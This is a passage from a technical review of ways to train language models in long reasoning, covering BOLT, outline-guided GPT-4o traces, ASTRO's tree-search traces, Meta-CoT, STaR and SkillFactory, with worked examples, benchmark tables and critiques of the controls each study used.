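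Pang and colleagues do not report an experiment that isolates the effect of the long chains. In such an experiment, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would answer the same questions without the ten examples, the same filter would pick the best answers, and the 8B model would go through the same fine-tuning and online training. In Gandhi and colleagues' study, a set of web text with the behaviours left out served as this control. Without a similar control, BOLT's results show that the whole pipeline works but not how much the taught behaviour contributes.

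The experiment with the pretrained Llama has a similar limit. Pang and colleagues point out that this model beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had tuned on a large amount of human-annotated data, by 23 points on Arena-Hard-SC. But the 70B model that wrote the traces was itself instruction-tuned, so the small model learns indirectly from human annotators through the 70B model's answers. Reward models also learn from judgments of answer quality. The result still shows that a model can go from pre-training to long reasoning without a separate stage of ordinary instruction tuning.

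The 70B model gives the clearest evidence because it was trained on its own traces. No larger model supplied knowledge or better answers, so the gain must come from the long chains, the selection of the best responses, the online training, or some combination of these.

### Is BOLT "without distillation"?

The paper's full title ends with "without distillation", but the abstract makes the narrower claim that the method avoids distillation from models like o1. Whether the title is accurate depends on the model and on what counts as distillation.

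If distillation requires the teacher to be a stronger reasoning model, BOLT's title is right for all three models, because Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct does not write long reasoning traces unless a prompt leads it to. Many researchers use the word more broadly, for any training of one model on a stronger model's output. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, for example, describes distilling short chains from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model either. In that sense, the 7B and 8B BOLT models are distilled and the 70B model is not, because its data are self-generated, apart from whatever the ten examples contributed.

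Someone who wants to build a strong reasoning model and has no stronger one to copy can learn something from the 70B result. The 7B and 8B results show that a small model can learn long reasoning from a large ordinary model. This is easier than finding a reasoning model to copy, but it still requires the large model. Later work has compared other ways of making data with BOLT, though Sprague and colleagues altered it when they used it as a baseline.

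Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* that distilling long chains mainly passes on patterns of reasoning, and that the facts in the traces matter little. In their test, models improved substantially after fine-tuning only on problems they had already mastered. If they are right, much of what a reasoning model would teach is a way of reasoning, and BOLT's assumption that a handful of examples can convey it looks more reasonable.

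### Outlines from o1, text from GPT-4o

In *One Missing Piece for Open-Source Reasoning Models* (ACL 2025 industry track), Chae, Kang and colleagues also built long traces with a model that does not normally write them. They did test what happens in RL afterwards. Unlike Pang and colleagues, they openly used outlines from a reasoning model.

They began with 1,000 questions and collected by hand the outlines of o1's reasoning that the ChatGPT website shows to users. For the 3, 6, 7 puzzle, the outline could be: understand the rules, try to get near 24, check the total, look at the factors of 24, verify. They also recorded how many tokens o1 used for thinking.

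GPT-4o then handled new questions in stages. A program picked suitable outlines from the 1,000 to serve as examples, preferring questions from the same field and with a similar amount of thinking. It measured the similarity of two token counts $x$ and $y$ as

$$1-\left|\frac{\min(x,y)}{\max(x,y)}-1\right|$$

which is just the smaller count divided by the larger. A question that took 1,000 tokens and one that took 2,000 have a similarity of 0.5. With the examples in its prompt, GPT-4o decided how many steps the new question needed, wrote an outline, and then wrote out one step at a time. At each step it saw its reasoning so far, the current heading and the next one. Chae and colleagues added this structure because ordinary models lose the thread in long texts.

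Without o1's outlines as examples, GPT-4o made linear plans without verification or alternative solutions. This supports BOLT's premise that an ordinary model can produce these behaviours but needs to see them first. Finally, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer, and 76% passed. The finished dataset, the Long CoT Collection, has 100,000 traces, some of them 20,000 tokens long. When simply asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o rarely wrote more than 1,000 tokens.

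Chae and colleagues describe the traces as rich in phrases that signal a change of course, such as "Wait". Their own count suggests otherwise:

| Text in the trace | GPT-4o | Long CoT Collection | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| Words beginning "Verif" | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| A question mark | 0% | 27% | 87% |
| "Let's" | 37% | 100% | 92% |

Each figure is the share of traces in which the item appears. The collection has more checking than plain GPT-4o's traces, but far fewer interruptions than R1's. The method may explain this, because a model that follows a finished outline is unlikely to find halfway through that its approach is wrong. An outline can include a step for trying something else, but that change is planned before the mistake occurs.

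### What the outlines did for later training

Chae and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on the collection. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctorate-level science questions.

| Model | GPQA Diamond, before and after | MMLU-Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.7% → 36.4% | 43.7% → 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.6% → 39.9% | 49.9% → 51.4% |

Llama improves a lot on GPQA, but Qwen gets only about five more questions right. Models with 7 billion parameters that were trained directly on R1's traces scored 38.9% to 49.1% on GPQA, so the collection can match the weakest of them but not the best. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that it does not improve dramatically on direct distillation.

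The models also got up to 32 attempts at each mathematics problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was right. Llama did better after fine-tuning at every number of attempts. Qwen did better only with 16 or 32 attempts, because the unmodified Qwen soon stopped finding new solutions. The fine-tuned Qwen's more varied attempts give RL more to learn from, even though its first answers are no better.

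Because computing power was limited, the RL experiment used a much smaller model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, trained with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each. Without the collection, RL raised the score on MATH-500 by 5.4% and on GPQA by 5.6%. With it, the gains were 13.3% and 11.5%.

This is direct evidence that long traces from ordinary models can prepare a model for RL, but it comes from a single very small model. There is also no comparison with short GPT-4o solutions to the same questions, and the 0.5B model had much to learn from 100,000 worked answers of any kind. The reward may also have favoured the prepared model, since it scored how close a trace's length came to o1-mini's, as well as the answer and the format. If a model already writes traces of suitable length, RL can focus on improving its answers.

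Chae and colleagues also made two shorter versions of the collection by limiting the number of steps in each outline. Training on the full version gave 66.6% on MATH-500, compared with 60.7% for the half-length version and 57.6% for the quarter-length version. When an outline had very few steps, GPT-4o had to fit too much into each one, which made the reasoning confusing. Length seems to help when it leaves room for more steps, which fits Gandhi and colleagues' control experiments, where filler tokens did not help.

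### Training on the model's own thoughts

Other researchers have tried to do without the larger model. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) describes a method called BoLT, which is separate from Pang and colleagues' BOLT and works on web text instead of questions. The model writes the thoughts that might lie behind a passage and trains on the passage together with those thoughts. The improved model then writes better thoughts.

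Over several rounds, the model steadily improved on MATH problems and did much better than a model trained on the raw text. Its score on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, fell from round to round but stayed above the raw-text model's. Training on so much mathematical text may have weakened the model's ability to understand everyday language, which word problems require. BOLT's ten varied examples and broad mixture of questions should make this kind of loss less likely.

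Mitra and Ulukus (2025), in *Semantic Soft Bootstrapping*, go further and try to teach long reasoning without RL. They argue that RL on checked answers gives little feedback per attempt and needs a lot of compute, so they use self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher.

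## Monte Carlo tree search rollouts rewritten as reasoning: ASTRO

In Chae and colleagues' traces, GPT-4o followed an outline, so it planned each change of approach before any mistake had occurred. A tree search produces real mistakes. The model tries many partial solutions, a program checks the answer each one leads to, and the record shows which steps were wrong and where a better path began. Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025), from Meta and the University of Washington, turned such records into training text for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *ASTRO* (Autoregressive Search-Taught Reasoner). They are a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared dialogues with monologues.

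Most open attempts to build reasoning models had copied an existing reasoning model or started from models that already checked and revised their work. Kim and colleagues wanted to know whether a model that didn't do this could learn to. Their method collects right and wrong solutions with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), rewrites them as prose for SFT, and then applies RL.

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to use MCTS with language models. It can run while a model answers a question, which leaves the weights unchanged, or it can produce training data. According to the paper, search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer, as in mathematics and code. ASTRO uses MCTS to produce training data. The trained model then writes its whole search as one text, with no search program around it.

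### Growing the tree

Each node of the tree holds the problem and the steps written so far, and each branch adds one more step, written by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For every problem, the search repeats selection, expansion and backpropagation 32 times.

Selection determines where to search next. Starting from the bare problem, the search moves down the tree, and at each node $S$ it takes the next step $a_i$ with the highest value of

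$$Q(S,a_i) + c\,\pi(a_i\mid S)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(S)}}{1+N(S,a_i)}$$

This rule is called PUCT, and Kim and colleagues take it from the 2016 paper on the Go program AlphaGo. $Q$ is the average success of solutions that contain the step. The prior $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the step. $N(S)$ and $N(S,a_i)$ count visits to the node and to the step. The constant $c$, which Kim and colleagues set to 1, controls how much the search favours steps it has rarely tried.

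Suppose the search has visited a node nine times and always taken the same one of two possible steps.

| Step | $Q$ | Prior | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.6 | 9 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 3 ÷ 10 = 0.68 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 + 0.4 × 3 ÷ 1 = 1.45 |

The search now takes the second step, although its $Q$ is only half as high. The bonus shrinks with every visit, so if the second step's $Q$ stayed at 0.25, the first step would be ahead again after two visits, at 0.70 against 0.69.

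Expansion adds eight new steps, proposed by the model, at the node that selection has reached. The model then completes the solution 16 times from each step, and these completions are the rollouts. The step's reward $R$ is the share of its rollouts that end in the correct answer, so four correct rollouts out of 16 give 0.25. A step can therefore have a $Q$ before its first visit. One expansion takes 128 rollouts, and a full search takes up to 4,096.

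Backpropagation carries the results back up the tree. It raises the visit counts along the path and recomputes $Q$ for each step on it. If $S'$ is the node that a step leads to, then

$$Q(S,a) = \frac{\sum_i Q(S',a_i)\,N(S',a_i) + R(S')}{\sum_i N(S',a_i) + 1}$$

This is an average of the step's own rollout score and the scores of everything below it, weighted by visits. The 3, 6, 7 puzzle, with target 24, gives a tree small enough to follow by hand:

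```
Start: make 24 from 3, 6 and 7
|
+-- A: 7 - 3 = 4   (4 and 6 left)
|   +-- B: 4 + 6 = 10    wrong
|   +-- C: 4 x 6 = 24    right
|
+-- D: 3 x 6 = 18  (7 and 18 left)
    +-- E: 18 + 7 = 25   wrong
```

Suppose four of the 16 rollouts from A reach 24. A then starts at 0.25. The search next visits B, which scores 0, and C, which scores 1. A's new value is the average, (0 + 1 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.42. No rollout from D can reach 24, so D stays at 0 and the search visits it less and less often.

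### From the tree to prose

Linearisation in ASTRO does not copy out the whole search. A program collects the endings of the tree and sorts them into right and wrong. It then picks one right ending and up to two wrong ones, and joins the paths that lead to them. The last path always ends in the correct answer, and no two wrong endings in a trace may give the same answer. The small tree allows several sequences:

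| Wrong endings used | Sequence | Type of return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Start, A, C | None |
| B | Start, A, B, A, C | Backtrack to A |
| E | Start, D, E, Start, A, C | Restart |
| E and B | Start, D, E, Start, A, B, A, C | One of each |

A solution that reaches the correct answer must also pass a quality check, because it may have got there by luck. Llama-3.3 checks each one eight times for skipped calculations, missing cases and guesses. Only solutions that pass all eight checks qualify.

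The same model then rewrites the sequence as continuous prose, one node at a time, with instructions to add no reasoning of its own. At each return the program inserts fixed phrases. For the second sequence in the table, the result could look like this (the sentences about the puzzle are invented):

| Part of the trace | Text |
|---|---|
| A | "7 − 3 = 4, which leaves 4 and 6." |
| B | "Adding them gives 4 + 6 = 10." |
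| Fixed question | "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?" |
| Fixed verdict | "I'm not sure if we're solving the problem correctly so far." |
| Return to A | "Let's go back to where we got 4 from 7 − 3." |
| C | "Multiplying instead, 4 × 6 = 24." |
| Fixed question | "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?" |
| Fixed verdict | "Our solution seems to be correct so far." |

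The program inserts the question after good steps as well as bad ones, so after asking it the model has to learn to judge whether the step was good. If the question appeared only before a return to an earlier step, it would always mean that something was wrong.

However, the trace contains no reason for the verdict. In Stream of Search, a line such as "25,24 unequal" comes before each return. In ASTRO, the doubt comes from comparing the answer with an answer key, which the model will not have when it solves a new problem. In Countdown, the model could still notice that 10 is not 24, but in a competition problem a wrong answer may look as plausible as a right one. SFT can therefore teach the model to ask whether its answer is right without teaching it how to tell.

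ASTRO's returns also differ slightly from backtracking as defined earlier. Like retries, they always follow a complete attempt with a wrong answer, but many go back to a shared step and keep the work before it.

### The training data

The problems came from the MATH training set, the American competitions AMC and AIME, and the Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) forum.

| Source | Trees | Trees with a usable solution | Direct solutions | Solutions with returns | Backtracks | Restarts |
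|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6,912 | 6,118 | 5,838 | 6,698 | 3,817 | 4,191 |
| AMC and AIME | 2,480 | 1,812 | 1,746 | 4,012 | 3,268 | 1,341 |
| AoPS forum | 11,329 | 6,069 | 4,706 | 13,067 | 11,608 | 2,636 |
| Total | 20,721 | 13,999 | 12,290 | 23,777 | 18,693 | 8,168 |

Linearising the search trees produced 105,000 solutions, from which Kim and colleagues sampled about 36,100. A third of these go straight to the answer, and the rest backtrack slightly more than once on average. Nearly half of the trees for forum problems produced no usable solutions, which skews the data towards problems that Llama-3.3 can already solve.

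SFT took one pass over the data and about 40 minutes on 64 H100 GPUs. Unlike the Self-Backtracking team, Kim and colleagues trained on every token, including the wrong steps.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the data used to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so the data are not quite self-generated. The two models are the same size, but the newer one scores 10 points higher on MATH-500, so some of its ability may have passed to the older model along with the search behaviour.

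### Reinforcement learning and the scores

Kim and colleagues chose the RL problems with cold start in mind. The fine-tuned model attempted about 25,100 problems 64 times each. They removed the 4,215 problems it never solved and about 12,200 it solved at least three-quarters of the time, which left 8,680.

The algorithm was GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, with four attempts in each group. One run took about ten days on 256 H100 GPUs. Over the run, the average trace grew from under 2,000 tokens to about 6,000, and the share of correct attempts on the training problems rose from under 30% to over 60%.

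Scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt. For AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, Kim and colleagues averaged ASTRO's scores over 16 runs, because these tests have only 40 and 30 problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (starting model) | 65.8 | 37.5 | 10.0 |
| After SFT on ASTRO traces | 69.6 | 51.9 | 16.3 or 13.3 |
| After SFT and RL | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |
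| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (writer of the data) | 75.8 | 57.5 | 26.7 |

The two AIME scores after SFT come from different tables in the paper. The introduction repeats the lower one, 13.3%, and gives 55.0% for AMC, where both tables give 51.9%. A single run on 30 or 40 problems could produce 13.3% and 55.0%, so these scores may come from an evaluation without averaging.

The final model beats the model that wrote its training data on all three tests. It also does better than two other methods applied to the same starting model: Step-KTO, which trains on feedback about individual steps, and SPOC, which trains the model to correct itself. When applied to Llama-3.3, however, both methods reached 70.0% on AMC, ahead of ASTRO. Kim and colleagues also tried ASTRO on Llama-3.3 but report no results for it; during training, the traces became extremely long and the scores collapsed.

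### How much the backtracking text adds

ASTRO traces differ from ordinary training data in two ways. They include backtracking, and the correct path in each one was found by search and passed eight quality checks. To separate the effects of these differences, Kim and colleagues trained a control model on the same number of examples from the same trees, using only solutions that go straight to the answer. They then ran the same RL on the same problems.

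| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control after SFT | 65.8 | 45.2 | 16.7 |
| Control after SFT and RL | 79.8 | 60.5 | 27.1 |
| ASTRO after SFT and RL | 81.8 | 64.4 | 30.0 |
| Total gain with ASTRO | 16.0 | 26.9 | 20.0 |
| Gain without backtracking text | 14.0 | 23.0 | 17.1 |
| Difference | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

Between 85% and 88% of ASTRO's gain on each test comes without any backtracking text. Kim and colleagues call the remaining margins nontrivial and conclude that the search behaviour matters. ASTRO beat the control on all three tests and stayed ahead through most of RL. But each result rests on one training run, and the differences are only 10 problems (two points) on MATH-500, about one and a half on AMC and just under one on AIME. Averaging over 16 runs reduces the luck in sampling answers, but it does not make a 30-problem test more representative.

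After SFT alone, the ASTRO model led on MATH-500 and AMC but trailed the control on AIME, whichever of its two AIME scores is right.

The control also shows that most of the gain arises during RL. On MATH-500, fine-tuning on direct solutions added nothing, and RL then added 14 points. Kim and colleagues did not run RL on the starting model without SFT, so it is unclear whether the direct solutions prepared the model for RL or RL would have worked nearly as well without them.

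ASTRO's small margin differs sharply from the Countdown results, where a single backtrack per example added more than 25 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. ASTRO's 70-billion-parameter model already solves two-thirds of MATH-500, which gives RL far more successes to build on. Repeated guessing also helps more in Countdown than in competition mathematics. The small margin is consistent with Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' finding that verification and backtracking contributed very little to the problems Qwen2.5-7B could solve only after RL.

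The comparison does not adjust for trace length. During RL, the control's average trace on the training problems grew from about 1,000 tokens to about 2,000, a third of ASTRO's final length. With the tokens ASTRO uses for one answer, the control could write about three and return the most common. When Kim and colleagues scored the most common of eight answers, ASTRO's lead shrank to 1.0 point on AMC (68.8% against 67.8%) and 1.7 points on AIME (32.0% against 30.3%). They did not compare the models at equal token counts, as Qin and colleagues did for Countdown and Sudoku.

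### Backtracks and accuracy

Kim and colleagues also saved the model at many points during RL, then counted each version's backtracks on the three tests and measured its accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.82 for MATH-500 and 0.85 for both AMC and AIME. They take this as a strong sign that learning to backtrack more often helps the model solve hard problems.

The correlation is weak evidence for that claim because it is measured across checkpoints of a single training run, and both accuracy and the number of backtracks rose as RL went on. Anything else that grew steadily during the run would show a similar correlation, as answer length did, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.86. The control model also became more accurate during RL, although nobody had taught it to backtrack. A better test would take one checkpoint, prevent it from writing the phrases that begin a backtrack,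 and measure how far its accuracy falls.

In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) prompted several models to reflect and correct themselves, and found that a model's answers were more likely to be wrong when they contained self-correction, probably because harder problems cause both the corrections and the errors. Their results support ASTRO's premise about Llama. With ordinary prompts, every model they tested admitted a mistake in fewer than 0.5% of its solutions. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 25.7% when a prompt demanded thinking and verification, but its accuracy did not improve consistently.

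Two sample traces in *ASTRO* show what the learned checks can do. In the first, the model after SFT works on a problem about a woman's walk to a coffee shop. It makes an algebra mistake and arrives at a walking speed of 10.81 kilometres per hour. It then checks its work but misses the mistake, concluding that the solution seems correct. Several steps later, it reaches a total of 237.84 minutes, flags this result as doubtful, goes back to the definitions and finds the correct answer, 204.

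In the second trace, the model after RL looks for a list of whole numbers with sum 30, a single most common value of 9, and a median that is a whole number missing from the list. It first answers 242, using the list 4, 8, 9, 9, whose median is 8.5. It starts again and gets the same answer, although the training data never repeat a wrong answer within a trace. It then finds the list 5, 7, 9, 9 but rejects it because it has not sorted the numbers before taking the median. After going back five times, always to the beginning or to the list of conditions, it returns to 5, 7, 9, 9 and gives the correct answer, 236. The checks did change the final answer, but the model repeated similar work many times and was not good at finding the step that had gone wrong.

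### Meta-CoT, the earlier proposal

Xiang and colleagues had proposed a similar plan in January 2025, half a year before ASTRO. They start from much the same premise as Stream of Search, that ordinary text leaves out the thinking behind a solution. For a question $q$, they describe how a solution comes about as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the written steps, $a$ is the answer, and $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the thoughts that the written solution omits. They call these thoughts the meta chain of thought, or Meta-CoT.

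One of their examples is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that turns around a set of points. Its solution fits in a few sentences and needs no advanced knowledge, yet very few contestants found it. A reader can follow the solution, but its first step makes sense only to someone who already knows how it ends.

To recover the missing thoughts, Xiang and colleagues suggested running a search, writing it out as text, fine-tuning a model on the result and then applying RL. They tried the search itself on one problem about seating twelve jurors at a round table, which Gemini 1.5 Pro solved in 8 of 128 attempts. To score a partial solution, they had the model complete it 128 times. One tree used up to 20 million tokens, cost about $100 and could take half an hour. At that price, ASTRO's 20,721 trees would have cost about $2 million.

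The written-out search was also poor training material. It backtracked too often, repeated itself, and abandoned partial solutions even when every completion from them had been correct. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the exploration bonus in MCTS. The search has to try unpromising branches to estimate their value, but a record of all those visits looks indecisive. The researchers then tried a search similar to A\* that stopped at the first correct answer, which gave a steadier trace with less backtracking, most of it around a few key steps.

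ASTRO avoids this problem differently. It uses MCTS to find right and wrong solutions, then turns them into a tidy trace that keeps at most two wrong paths and doesn't follow the order of the search.

The two teams also chose different selection rules. Xiang and colleagues used UCT, which leaves out the language model's prior. In its standard form, with $N$ visits to a node and $n$ to the step, the score is

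$$Q + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

UCT gives a step with no visits an infinite score, so the search tries every step at least once, whereas PUCT can leave an unlikely step unvisited. Xiang and colleagues preferred UCT because a step may be a whole passage of text, and the probabilities of different passages can be very uneven. Using them as priors could concentrate the search on a few high-probability steps.

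Xiang and colleagues did not train a model on these search trees, but in a simpler experiment they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sequences of up to eight attempts, the last of them correct. The model learned to make more attempts at harder problems, from 2.45 on average at the easiest level to 5.84 at the hardest, but its score improved by only 2%. They expected RL to provide most of the improvement and the exact format of the fine-tuning data to matter little. ASTRO's control experiment, published later, is consistent with this view.

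### Search trees for questions about images

Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, applied the same recipe to models that answer questions about images. They found that small vision-language models reason in general terms and rarely examine particular parts of a picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B mentioned an average of 1.4 regions per question and never backtracked. Plain RL raised the average to 1.8, but the model still never backtracked. The researchers therefore wanted each reasoning step to name a point in the image, which they call grounding.

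A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, carried out the search. Each node held a thought and a pair of coordinates. The search selected nodes with the standard UCT formula ($c=2$), and each expansion added up to three steps. On questions about spatial relations, the model got 61.5% right with a single answer, while the search found a correct answer for 96%. The known answers guided the search, so the 96% does not measure the model's ability, but it does show that search can supply correct solutions to questions the model usually gets wrong.

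Sarch and colleagues obtained about 30,000 traces from 1,500 questions. Some go straight to the right answer. Others contain a failed attempt, then the fixed phrase "Wait, this seems off", then a successful attempt. The switch between attempts can be abrupt. In one sample, where the model has to locate a button beside a person's name, it checks its first choice and says it is confident, and then the phrase appears without explanation. As with ASTRO, the doubt is there because the first attempt doesn't match the answer key.

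They fine-tuned small models on these traces and then applied GRPO. SAT-2 tests the spatial questions used in training, and BLINK tests other kinds of visual questions.

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | SAT-2 | BLINK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| RL alone | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Direct solutions with points, then RL | 63.3% | 46.2% |
| Search traces with points, then RL | 62.9% | 48.5% |
| Search traces without points, then RL | 58.7% | 45.4% |

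The third and fourth rows compare search traces with the large model's own successful answers, produced without search. Search made no difference on SAT-2 and raised the BLINK score by 2.3 points, about the margin of error on each score. A model that had to name points without prior fine-tuning never produced a valid answer, which is why Sarch and colleagues call search traces essential. But fine-tuning on the answers produced without search also solved this problem, as the third row shows. Removing the named points lowered the SAT-2 score by more than four points, so grounding seems to have mattered more there than search.

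The points also affected whether the model kept backtracking after RL. GPT-4o counted 0.47 backtracks per question from the model trained on search traces with points, and 0.02 from the model trained on traces without them. A taught behaviour can thus disappear during RL, as subgoal setting did in the Countdown experiments, if the model can get its reward without it.

### Search data in 2026

Later work has kept the search but changed how it becomes training text. Rejection sampling, a common approach, keeps only the best paths in a tree. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) also uses the bad ones. Its method compares good and bad paths for the same problem, describes what made the difference, and writes a new chain that avoids the known mistakes. Fine-tuning on 60,000 such chains gave about the same performance as fine-tuning on 590,000 examples from rejection sampling. The new chains draw on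 the failures without reproducing them, whereas ASTRO's training text includes each failure in full.

*Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) keeps failures in the training text but, like Self-Backtracking, excludes them from the loss. Its model answers questions about long videos by moving through a tree of segments. The training traces include deliberate mistakes, such as zooming in on the wrong segment, followed by a move to the correct one beside it. After fine-tuning on these traces, GRPO trains the model further, with a penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned version. Xiang and colleagues had listed masking mistakes in this way as an option for search traces in general, but noted that earlier work on searches and worked mathematics had trained on the wrong steps without visible harm.

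The third change is to run MCTS with the student model itself. *ViCo* (2026) does this to train a model to write code that reproduces a chart, inspect the result and revise the code. A stronger model's way of reasoning may not suit a weaker student and may disrupt patterns the student has already learned, especially when there are few examples. ViCo keeps only sequences in which every revision scores higher than the one before, so its examples contain no dead ends.

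## Data rearranged from the model's own attempts: SkillFactory

SkillFactory also takes its training text from the student model, but needs no tree search. The model attempts each question many times, and a program joins some of the right and wrong attempts into one trace, with a check after each attempt. SkillFactory builds on STaR, which Gandhi and colleagues used to improve their Stream of Search model.

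### STaR keeps only the right answers

Worked reasoning is expensive to collect, so *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) has a model write its own. The method needs questions, their final answers and about ten worked examples. With the examples in its prompt, the model writes a chain of thought and an answer for each question. A program discards the chains that end in a wrong answer, and the model learns from the rest through SFT. The improved model writes the chains for the next round, but each round of training starts from the original weights.

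This is close to a simple form of RL, whose update is

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the question, $\hat r_i$ the model's chain, $\hat y_i$ its answer and $y_i$ the known answer. The first factor is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts at the 3, 6, 7 puzzle score 0, 0, 0 and 1, STaR trains only on the fourth. GRPO would also make the three wrong attempts less likely.

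Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with examples in its prompt, 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and 68.8% after STaR. On GSM8K, the three scores were 3.1%, 5.8% and 10.1%. STaR could not improve the smaller GPT-2 even on addition, because the method needs a model that already does better than chance.

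STaR cannot teach a model to recover from mistakes if the model doesn't already do so. STaR's filter discards every chain that ends in a wrong answer, so the model never trains on one of those chains followed by a check and a better attempt. STaR does keep chains that contain a false start but end correctly, so it can strengthen an existing habit of recovery, as it did with Stream of Search.

Zelikman and colleagues noticed a related problem. Learning stops once the model can't solve any new questions. For each failed question, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, asked for a chain leading to it, and removed the hint from the training text. This method, which they called rationalisation, raised the score on CommonsenseQA to 72.5% but added only 0.6 points on GSM8K. It doesn't teach the model to recover from mistakes either, since a model given the answer is unlikely to make one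 first.

### From 64 attempts to a trace

SkillFactory, which Sprague and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, uses the model's wrong attempts as well as its correct ones. The main experiments start with 4,000 Countdown puzzles that have three numbers each. The model answers each puzzle 64 times, 16 with each of four prompts. One prompt asks only for step-by-step thinking. The others ask the model to write a plan first, to weigh several answers separated by the word "Alternatively", or to begin by rewriting the question.

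The same model then judges every attempt four times. Its prompt contains the puzzle, the attempt, two worked examples of judging and an instruction not to correct the answer. Each check ends with the verdict "Correct" or "Incorrect". A program keeps only the checks whose verdict is accurate and discards any attempt left with none.

To assemble each trace, the program draws one to five right attempts and a smaller number of wrong ones, possibly none. It shuffles them, keeping one right attempt for the end. It puts each attempt's check after the attempt, then adds a linking phrase that leads to the next one. Tags mark where the attempts and checks begin and end.

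A trace with one wrong attempt must therefore contain at least two right ones. The example below, for the 3, 6, 7 puzzle with target 24, is invented except for the linking phrases, which come from Sprague and colleagues' published list.

| Part of the trace | Text |
|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | "3 × 6 = 18, and 18 + 7 = 25. My answer is 3 × 6 + 7." |
| Check | "3 × 6 = 18, and 18 + 7 = 25. This is not 24. Verdict: Incorrect." |
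| Linking phrase | "My previous answer was incorrect. I will now try again." |
| Attempt 2 | "Plan: make a 4 and multiply it by 6. 7 − 3 = 4, so my answer is (7 − 3) × 6." |
| Check | "7 − 3 = 4, and 4 × 6 = 24. Verdict: Correct." |
| Linking phrase | "I believe that was the right answer, but let me make sure." |
| Attempt 3 | "6 goes into 24 four times. 7 − 3 = 4, so my answer is 6 × (7 − 3)." |
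| Check | "7 − 3 = 4, and 6 × 4 = 24. Verdict: Correct." |
| Final answer | (7 − 3) × 6 |

The behaviours in this trace are verification and retrying. Each new attempt starts from the beginning, so the trace doesn't teach backtracking to an earlier step.

The rules for drawing attempts also mean that most retries follow a right answer. If there are enough attempts of both kinds, traces average three right attempts and one wrong one, and about 46% of traces have no wrong attempt. Only one retry in three corrects a mistake, and the rest solve a problem the model has already solved.

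Each check in SkillFactory includes a reason, unlike ASTRO's fixed verdicts. But the program tests only the verdict, so a check with faulty arithmetic still passes if it rejects a wrong answer.

*Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) found an advantage in training on a model's own mistakes rather than invented ones. It studied a model that marks objects in images and then adjusts the marks. When the training examples started from correct marks shifted at random, the model learned to make poor first guesses that it could then correct. This stopped when the examples started from the model's own guesses.

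### Harder Countdown puzzles

Sprague and colleagues fine-tuned each model with two passes over its own traces. They then ran 150 steps of GRPO on 1,000 other three-number puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the average share of four-, five- and six-number puzzles solved. These puzzles are harder than any in training.

| Model | Before training | After SkillFactory SFT | After RL alone | After SkillFactory SFT and RL |
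|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 1.9% | 2.8% | 15.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.4% | 28.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B (instruction-tuned) | 23.6% | 37.5% | 51.1% | 65.3% |

SkillFactory beat RL alone with all three models, by 9 to 14 points. With the smallest model, nearly all of the gain came from four-number puzzles, where SkillFactory solved 42.1% and RL alone solved 18.7%. On six-number puzzles they scored about the same, 13.9% and 14.1%. With the larger models, SkillFactory clearly beat RL alone on all three puzzle sizes.

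The 1.5B model gained almost nothing from SFT, as expected of priming, which aims to instill a habit and leave the score gains to RL. But SFT alone raised the scores of the two 7B models by about 14 points, and it took the 7B Qwen slightly past the level that RL alone reached.

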